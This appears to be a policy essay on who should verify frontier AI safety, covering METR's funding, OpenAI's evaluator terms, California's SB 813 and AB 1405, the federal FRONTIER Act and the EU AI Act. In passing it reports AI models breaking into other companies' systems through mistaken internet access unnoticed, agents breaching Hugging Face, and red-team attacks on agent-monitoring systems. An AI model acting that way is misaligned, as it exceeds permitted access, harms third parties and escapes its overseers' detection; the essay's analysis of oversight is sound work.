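METR's funding has grown quickly. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $17 million for METR, part of $38 million that a group of philanthropists had put into a joint project with the research organisation RAND. On 14 August 2026, METR said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compared that with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's growth, since donors may pay a commitment over several years. The $17 million announced in 2024 also exceeded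 the contributions METR recorded for that year.

With $71 million, an organisation of METR's size can turn down a developer's terms without laying anyone off. METR did not charge OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face breach, for example, so it had no fee to lose by criticising the company. But the money does not buy access. METR said in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that evaluators needed formal arrangements and access commitments from developers, and that it had none yet. It now has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but only because both companies chose to sign them.

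AVERI follows a similar policy. According to MINT Research, AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, and it took no payment for testing one of Google's models. Brundage does not expect donations to fund large-scale auditing. He has suggested a pooled industry fund, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

He has good reason to look beyond donors. Tech Policy Press called philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" for a large field of evaluators. If donors paid for the annual audits that Illinois will require, charities would be covering a routine compliance cost for some of the world's richest companies. Some evaluators will turn to investors instead, as Vals AI did in August when it announced $40 million in new funding. Investors expect a return, so these evaluators will usually need paying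 customers.

### The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic

David Sacks and other critics do not accept any of this as proof of independence. They point to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

That reply addresses only part of the charge. METR's published summary of its donation rule covers employees of frontier developers but does not mention their investors, and the rule cannot resolve the complaint about friendships. Some of the links are also old. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that received about $1.5 million in 2022 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario. METR became a separate organisation in late 2023 and does not name Open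 Philanthropy among its supporters today.

METR's published work gives some evidence on whether such ties have made it lenient. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported new vulnerabilities from a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. This evidence is modest, because a company that invites outsiders to attack its systems wants to hear about the vulnerabilities they find. A better test would be whether METR published a finding that Anthropic wanted to keep quiet, such as evidence that it had broken a promise.

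METR's donors may push it the other way. Its stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and people who fund that mission are unlikely to want it to offer reassurance on a company's behalf. A critic could just as fairly complain that METR has a reason to find danger. Using several evaluators, as the letter proposes, would partly address both suspicions, provided that some of them have friends and donors different from METR's.

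### The developer that picks a laxer evaluator

A professional body can criticise an evaluator that breaks its rules, but it has no power over a developer that hires someone else. Anthropic's choice of Accenture showed how little a developer risks, since the contract went ahead despite conflicting with a letter that Hinton and many other prominent researchers had signed.

OpenAI's agreements of November were a harder test, because the company chose evaluators the profession respects. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found that the four evaluators each had different terms. OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo Research may speak to, and must approve in advance the models, documents and researchers that Transluce can use. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The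 letter had asked for equal access at the level of safety staff, and within two months four leading evaluators had accepted less. They may have reasoned that partial access was better than none. Common terms usually break down this way, because each evaluator has a good reason to make an exception.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, says developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Under that approach, the developer decides how thorough each assessment is.

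Defenders of professional rules can reply that publicity is a kind of punishment. Researchers pointed out within a day that OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise. They could do so because the evaluators had published their terms and there was a known standard to compare them with. Criticism has not yet changed those terms, but customers and insurers could do more. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, a product-testing business. An insurer that refused to cover developers without an AAL-2 audit would give them a financial reason to avoid lax evaluators.

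A legal duty also has a weakness. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. By contrast, Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. Both could be right about different companies. A developer that wants to find its faults may cooperate better with an evaluator it respects, but one that wants only a certificate will look for the easiest evaluator unless a law stops it.

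Many who support professional rules therefore want legislation as well. Hinton, who signed the September letter, joined around 400 scientists the following month in signing a letter about AI systems that can hack. Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that they believe voluntary industry commitments are not enough and that such systems need independent oversight.

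## The case for private auditors licensed by government

If the law required developers to hire licensed auditors, a developer could no longer hire an evaluator that ignores the profession's rules instead. Supporters of this approach want the government to decide how safe a model must be and private organisations to work out how to test it. They worry that testing methods written into law would soon fall behind the science.

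### Regulatory markets

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early account, describes a system in which governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, to develop ways of reaching them. Each AI company buys the services of one of several licensed regulators, which then regulates it directly under government oversight.

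In Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), private regulators can write requirements for their clients, monitor compliance and penalise violations, according to a passage quoted in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later proposal that borrows heavily from theirs. Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to invent new tools, some of which would use AI.

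One danger is that regulators will compete by being lenient. The 2020 version tries to prevent this by stipulating that every licensed regulator must achieve the outcome the government has set. A company can then choose a regulator that is cheaper or less disruptive, but not one that accepts a laxer result.

This works only if the government can tell whether a private regulator has reached the outcome. With air pollution, an agency could measure the air near a factory without relying on the factory's regulator. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe as directly, and the government can't wait to count catastrophes when the aim is to prevent them. Hadfield and Clark do not think regulatory markets will work in all circumstances.

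### Fathom's version

Fathom, which Andrew Freedman co-founded and runs, has turned the idea into proposals for legislation. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* sets out its scheme of licensed IVOs. As in Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would set outcome-based standards, and the IVOs would compete to check whether AI systems meet them.

The two schemes differ on penalties. Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that Hadfield and Clark's private regulator could punish a client without cutting off its own income. Fathom's IVO cannot, because refusing to certify a company risks losing a paying client. A regulator that could impose small fines would find it easier to act on minor breaches.

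Fathom's model is also voluntary. Companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and what Fathom calls "legal clarity", which Scholl describes as partial protection from certain forms of liability. This protection gives companies a reason to volunteer for an examination they might fail, but it is the same whichever IVO certifies them, so they also have a reason to look for a lenient one.

Freedman hoped that other states would copy California's version and create a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal" (*How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, reproduced by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office). By August 2026 he was supporting a compulsory federal scheme. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued for the FRONTIER Act, citing that summer's hacking incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its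 records and found three earlier break-ins by its own models. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access, and months before the search the models had used it to get into the systems of three other companies. Nobody had detected the intrusions at the time, and the public learned of them only because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

The example is good evidence that someone other than the developer should be entitled to inspect the records, but weaker evidence that an outsider would have found the intrusions, since Anthropic had the same records for months and missed them.

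Freedman and Hadfield also expect a legal requirement to create a profession of verifiers. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research, along with security and accounting firms, already have much of the expertise, and guaranteed demand would draw more engineers away from the developers. Insurers could then cover frontier AI, which is difficult today because they have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. They would have reason to support strict verifiers, because they would have to pay if a verifier missed something. The liability protection in Fathom's original model would weaken this incentive, since insurers have less reason to care about harms for which nobody can sue their clients.

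### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom signed both of California's laws on 9 September 2026. Neither requires an AI company to commission an audit.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of that bill. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An applicant must submit its qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must then consider four things:

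- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the right methods for doing so;
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise;
- whether it identifies and manages its conflicts of interest;
- whether it is free of the assessed company's control and does not depend on that company for its operations or management.

An IVO may accept payment from the company at reasonable market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the findings. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding that could affect its independence. The agency can consider ending an IVO's designation for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity, among other grounds.

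This is accreditation rather than licensing, because auditors without the designation can still do the same work. The agency must also set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help set the standards for its own auditors.

Earlier versions of SB 813 were closer to a regulatory market. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises one that would have let private bodies certify AI systems and created a legal presumption that could protect developers in civil suits. A later version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law has neither the presumption nor the advanced standard. Because the state sets no outcome, IVOs have no common target to compete over. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office accurately describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework".

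The remaining liability protection is slight. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer could cite a careful audit in its defence, but a victim's lawyers would presumably cite any problem that the auditor had listed and the developer had not addressed. A company with doubts about its model might therefore prefer not to commission an audit.

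AB 1405 covers more auditors but requires less of them. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering with the same agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Embedded evaluators' work may meet this definition even if they don't call themselves auditors. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a team that checked whether Anthropic was following its framework would arguably have to register.

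To register, an auditor only has to provide its contact details, any certifications, the standards it applies and the basis for its claims about accuracy. It doesn't have to name its owners or donors, so the registry would not expose the undisclosed stakes that Bak-Coleman complained about in AEF-1.

The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest.
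- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any system or control that it designed, built or ran for the company.
- Someone working on an audit may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company during it.
- An auditor may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for, or a material part in, the subject of the audit.

The rule on interests would put a contract like Accenture's in doubt, though lawyers could argue over what is "reasonably" expected to impair independence. The ban on self-review matters especially for embedded teams, because an evaluator that helped a developer build a safeguard could not later audit it.

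AB 1405's rule on employment covers pending job offers, which AEF-1 omits. But auditors can join the company they audited as soon as the audit is over. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months, and legislators dropped that requirement. Legislators also exempted licensed accountants from the independence rules if the accountants follow their own profession's standards.

The auditor's report must set out the scope, the results and the evidence for them and, where appropriate, propose a remedy for each deficiency. It must also describe whether the company followed its own safety standards and note any gaps in the access it gave the auditor. This information would be valuable to the public, but the auditor has to give the report only to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving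 it a chance to correct the violation, and can refer the case to the state's Attorney General, but the law itself sets no fines.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would make verification compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It grew out of the broader Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* judged the section on IVOs to be the best part of that draft.

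Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's duties grow with its size. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report when it releases one and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years must publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to check that it complies. A developer with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also retain an IVO. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill would reach only a "handful of companies".

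The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. A company that follows weak rules could pass the annual audit, but an IVO would have to fail it.

The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets this standard if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model's help with a weapon, certain crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

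#### Who licenses, chooses and pays the IVO

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs. Before granting a licence, the official would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan for assessing developers is adequate. This independence test covers ties to the whole industry, while California's rule concerns an auditor's ties to the company it is auditing. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic could therefore count against it under the federal test even if it wanted to verify only Google.

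The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding, for example, that the IVO has lost its independence, that its methods have become obsolete, or that models it verified fail to meet the standard. In the last case, the IVO keeps its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make, which gives it a reason to report problems in writing.

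Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its own IVO, and the bill doesn't specify who pays. The separate annual auditor may take a fee from the developer if the amount doesn't depend on the results, but the bill has no equivalent rule for IVOs. The Under Secretary would have to write regulations on conflicts of interest and funding transparency, which might fill the gap. If those regulations didn't settle who pays, developers presumably would, since they do the hiring. The bill also doesn't set a minimum term for an engagement or restrict a developer's right to replace its IVO.

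It does much more about access. A developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer may impose security precautions only if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO's report must describe any material limit on its access. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. Under OpenAI's current agreements, the company chooses which of its staff Apollo Research may speak to.

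#### What follows a bad finding

An IVO must report at least every six months. If it finds a weakness, the bill sets a timetable:

1. The IVO sends its report and recommended corrections to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot soften the report first.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
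4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer passes the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a summary of the report along with a redacted copy. Officials can ask the Under Secretary to review redactions that they consider too broad.

A developer can still reject the advice. The bill fines companies that fail to respond, refuse access or misrepresent what they have done, but not those that decline a recommended correction. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory, so a developer's freedom to refuse would depend largely on how strict those regulations were.

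The government gains direct power over a model only when an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The first order can last up to 45 days in most cases, and renewable 90-day orders can follow. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on these grounds by any other route.

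OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows some of what this would change. The IVO's duties extend to models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype behind most of the damage. An IVO could have asked for the record of the June alert and interviewed the on-call team. OpenAI could not have limited the inquiry to a single week in July if earlier records were reasonably necessary for it. But an IVO that reports every six months would probably have been too slow to stop the agents. It would have been most useful for finding weak monitoring before the breach or establishing afterwards what went wrong.

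#### The state laws it would displace

The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names three state laws as targets: California's SB 53, which requires the published safety frameworks; New York's RAISE Act; and Illinois's audit law, SB 315. MINT Research describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits with published summaries. The federal bill would replace them with a similar audit and, for the largest companies, add the IVO's deeper assessment.

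The timing could leave a gap, because the ban on state rules has no delayed start, while developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and commission their first compliance audit. The IVO duty would begin later still, a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity for the work, and it would never begin if no applicant met the test.

If states could no longer regulate frontier developers' safety practices, California's auditor laws would probably survive, since they place duties on auditors, not developers. But the state's registered auditors would have less frontier work.

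The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July as its latest action. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Would developers shop for an easy verifier?

Scholl thinks licensing would fail because developers want approval quickly and cheaply. A verifier that did more than the government's minimum would use more of its clients' time and money, so they would switch to a rival. AI customers may care more about features than oversight, unlike someone buying a building, who wants strict fire inspections because they don't want it to burn down. Neither AI customers nor the developer would bear all the harm from a catastrophe.

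He adds that official recognition did not make credit rating agencies strict before 2008, and that penalties for poor auditing can be trivial. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of $745,000.

Scholl was responding to Freedman's article, which argued that IVOs working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. To prevent a race to the bottom, Fathom would require all verifiers to apply one public standard. The government could also revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field", so a verifier that went easy on a client would risk its whole business for one fee.

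Several parts of the FRONTIER Act support Freedman. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence once they make one of the listed findings, so a sympathetic official couldn't let a failed verifier off with a warning. The government can also revoke a licence without waiting for a disaster if a verified model turns out to be inadequately protected. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. If officials did this often and used a different IVO each time, a lenient verifier would run a real risk of being caught.

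The public standard still leaves developers room to seek out a favorable verifier, because it requires verifiers to weigh a model's expected benefits against its risks. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about the benefits. A developer could look for a careful IVO that was optimistic about what the model would do for medicine or the economy, and the Under Secretary would struggle to prove that such optimism was wrong. Regulations could narrow the problem by specifying how verifiers should estimate benefits.

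The market would also be tiny. If only a handful of companies must hire an IVO, each client could provide a large share of a verifier's income. An IVO would have to prove its independence from the AI industry while perhaps earning most of its money there. It is also harder to revoke a verifier's license when there are few verifiers, because removing one could leave a developer unable to comply with the law. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms for a similar reason.

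The bill also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the bill sets no fines for IVOs either, so losing the licence would be almost the only penalty for leniency. Losing it would ruin a specialist verifier, while a large consultancy could carry on with its other business.

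Developers get no such immunity, which helps Freedman's case, because they and their insurers could still face claims after a disaster.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for one. Scholl says people suggested this for rating agencies, but he thinks it would remove the competition that is supposed to make Fathom's verifiers improve their methods. It would remove competition for clients, but verifiers could still compete on accuracy if the government gave more assignments to those whose findings held up best when others repeated their work.

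## The case for state-assigned auditors with legal powers

A licence may show that an auditor is competent, but the developer can still choose which licensed auditor to hire. Unless the law prevents it, the developer can also decide what the auditor examines and refuse the auditor's requests. Supporters of state-assigned auditors want to take these decisions away from the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, makes an early version of this argument and compares the auditing of algorithms with auditing in finance, environmental protection and health.

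Raji and her colleagues focused mainly on outsiders who have no contract with the company they examine, such as academics and journalists. A company can't threaten to drop auditors it didn't hire, but it can cut off their data or threaten to sue. The paper therefore proposed that the law protect auditors' access and shield them from retaliation. An audit oversight board would vet auditors and check their work, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the firms that audit American public companies. A national system for reporting incidents would help auditors decide where to look. Raji and her colleagues concluded that audits were unlikely to make companies accountable without such arrangements.

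### Choice, scope and access

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", as CalMatters reported. METR takes no fees from developers, so a ban on fees would not relieve this pressure. If a public official decided who examined OpenAI next year, METR would have much less reason to keep OpenAI happy.

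Having the state assign auditors would do little good if the developer still set the scope of the audit. If OpenAI had been free to limit a state-assigned auditor to one week of July, as it limited METR and Redwood Research, the auditor would have missed the June alert. The auditor also needs a legal right to see records. Without that right, it has to choose between partial access and no access, the same choice four evaluators faced in November.

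State assignment would make auditors depend on the regulator for work, and an agency that had publicly called a model safe might not welcome an auditor who disagreed. This dependence seems less dangerous than depending on the developer, since the agency earns nothing from the model's release. But it is a good reason to assign auditors by lot, or by a published measure of their accuracy, instead of letting an official choose each one.

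### Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026. According to the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News, the order asked experts how California could change its law to:

- require frontier developers to embed a designated IVO on site for regular audits;
- have an IVO's standards govern the verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file;
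- advance a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would test on an ongoing basis;
- count loss-of-control incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, among those that developers must report.

Some of these ideas were in SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Developers would have hired their own auditors each year, and the state's Attorney General could have requested the unredacted report, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a panel of experts after the veto, argued for third-party evaluation but recognised that developers might be reluctant to share the necessary data. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, gave the example of a 2024 evaluation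 for which METR had received only "limited access". SB 53, the law that followed, doesn't require an outside audit.

The order also set earlier deadlines for California's two new auditor laws. The Government Operations Agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required, and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Both laws leave audits optional, so earlier deadlines alone would only give the state a list of qualified auditors sooner.

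### What California's report recommends

The response to the order, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. The Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reported Reich's complaint that a developer's staff cafeteria receives more oversight than its models.

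The agency recommends that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and that independent organisations verify compliance during training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a system in which licensed IVOs would turn the standards into testing procedures, assess models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings. Developers would have to provide "sufficient access". The eventual statute would need to let the auditor or the regulator decide what is sufficient, because developers would keep much of their current control if they could decide it themselves.

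The agency also recommends letting the state revoke the licence of an auditor that lacks independence or technical skill. But according to CalMatters, it asks the state only to consider assigning auditors. Without assignment, California would have a compulsory version of the licensed market, with stricter standards and a better-informed regulator. Hadfield's part in the work may help explain why the agency does not recommend assignment outright, since she has long argued for competition between licensed private regulators.

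#### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Under the report's recommendations, developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident. SB 53 gives them 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

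A shorter deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI disclosed the breach the day after it traced the activity to Hugging Face. The recommendation to expand the range of reportable incidents matters more, because SB 53 mostly covers events that cause death or injury or in which a catastrophic risk materialises. Even then, a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't help until the developer discovers the incident, and months passed before Anthropic found its models' three intrusions.

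The agency would also extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Former staff could then tell an auditor what they had seen with less fear of retaliation. Members of an embedded team might also be protected, depending on how legislators define "contractor."

#### Emergency shutdown orders

A further recommendation would let state officials order a developer to halt a model at once, but only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. CalMatters describes this as a power for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, though the developer could challenge it and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The Office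 of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate in advance that they could shut their models down. The agency also wants the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design its successors and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

A shutdown order, like the reporting deadline, depends on somebody noticing the problem. Auditors who examine a company's monitoring would therefore make this emergency power more useful, even if they never requested an order.

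None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". The state could adopt both without deciding who chooses the auditors. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the debate on independent evaluation.

### Illinois and the European Union

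Illinois's audit law, SB 315, will require annual audits from 2028, but auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer. Having the state assign these auditors might make their reports more honest, but it would not strengthen a weak framework.

The European Union's AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach. It doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to hire an outside auditor, but it gives the European Commission powers to investigate them itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to:

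- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model when the documents are not enough, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and appoint independent experts to do the work;
- require access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code;
- require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
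- fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing information or access.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million by refusing, whereas SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it does roughly what supporters of state-assigned auditors want. The expert owes the job to the Commission, and the developer faces a fine if it refuses access. But the Commission appoints experts case by case, which doesn't provide the continuous checking that California's agency recommends. The Act also mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market. Lawyers could dispute whether it applies to a prototype used only internally, like the one behind most of the damage in July.

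The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act, covers routine outside testing in more detail. As Tech Policy Press notes, it specifies when a developer needs independent assessments. Signatories promise to have qualified external evaluators test models that pose a systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. After releasing a model, they must also give some external evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against them for good-faith testing and publication.

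The Code still lets developers pick their evaluators. European law therefore leaves routine evaluation close to the client-pays model, with evaluators publicly appointed only for investigations. How much pressure evaluators feel to please developers may depend on how often the Commission repeats their work with its own experts.

### Who would pay, and who would control the money

A state can assign auditors without paying them. The developer could pay a fixed fee to whomever the state sends, in line with Brundage's suggestion. Many supporters still want to separate the auditor from the company's money, but they disagree about who should hold it.

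#### A levy

Under a levy, developers would have to pay the state, and an agency would use the money to pay auditors. Legislators would set the rate and the agency would control the spending, so a company couldn't reduce its payments after a bad report.

California's report recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud service intended to widen access to AI computing. The California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* says a framework for CalCompute is due to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reported on 1 December that the consortium behind CalCompute was still preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs.

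The surcharge would therefore fund a public service without making auditors more independent, because developers would still pay them directly. It would also make auditing slightly more expensive, which could discourage a developer from buying more auditing than the law required. A levy on revenue or computing power would avoid this problem.

#### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press in 2025 that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. They estimated this at about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies and compared it with the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company. The nonprofit running the fund would choose the assessors, rotate them after a set period, give them a protected channel for reporting interference and penalise companies that retaliated.

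But companies that contribute voluntarily can stop. The plan also relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If assessors found serious faults across the industry, the contributors would have a shared reason to cut their contributions. A law could make the contributions compulsory and leave the nonprofit in charge, which would protect the fund from both companies and politicians.

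The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single institution that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. The paper objects that safety claims rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. A body that controlled both accreditation and funding would have great influence over evaluators, so its governance would need as much care as theirs.

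#### A public budget

Taxpayers could also pay. The federal draft of June 2026 would have put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of licensing auditors and authorised $100 million a year for the Center. Developers have no direct control over a public budget, but legislators decide its size each year. A government that disliked oversight could cut funding for the agency that enforced the law without repealing the law itself.

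Whoever holds the money must also pay for computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the units AI companies bill for when people use their models. OpenAI paid for them, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). At that rate, a $10 million contribution would cover the tokens for 25 such investigations and leave nothing for salaries. A statute could require developers to supply the computing for free, as long as it also stopped them from deciding how much an auditor could use.

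### Powers of the auditor and powers of the regulator

Supporters generally want the auditor to find out what is happening and the regulator to decide what to do about it. The table shows one possible way to divide the work, using powers drawn from several laws and proposals.

| Power | Who would hold it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| See unredacted records and systems, and question staff | Auditor | The FRONTIER Act |
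| Turn public standards into tests | Auditor | California's November report |
| Send unredacted findings to the regulator | Auditor | California's November report |
| Receive a sworn statement from management about access and interference | Auditor and regulator | California's proposed rules for data brokers |
| License auditors and revoke licences | Regulator | California's November report; the FRONTIER Act |
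| Assign an auditor to a developer | Regulator | The EU AI Act, for the Commission's own evaluations; California's report, as an option to consider |
| Demand documents directly from a developer | Regulator | The EU AI Act |
| Fine a developer, or ask a court to do so | Regulator | The EU AI Act; SB 53 |
| Restrict or halt a model | Regulator | The EU AI Act; California's report, for emergencies |

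The sworn statement comes from the regulation of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California will require them to undergo independent audits every three years starting in 2028. Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* describes draft rules that would bar auditors from relying mainly on management's word or on the existence of a policy. An executive would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, what access the auditor had and that nobody had tried to influence the audit. A similar rule for AI would give an executive a personal reason not to quietly pressure an embedded team.

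Fines and shutdown orders should be left to the regulator because they can do great damage, and a company can hold a public body to account in court. Staff might also be less willing to talk to an auditor that could punish their company. But the auditor's right of access depends on the regulator's willingness to enforce it.

The regulator could be a new agency. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would create a California AI Safety Commission, an independent state body with authority to regulate frontier AI companies. A single body could develop expertise that the state now divides among the Government Operations Agency, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General, but it would also give companies a single target for lobbying.

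### Cost

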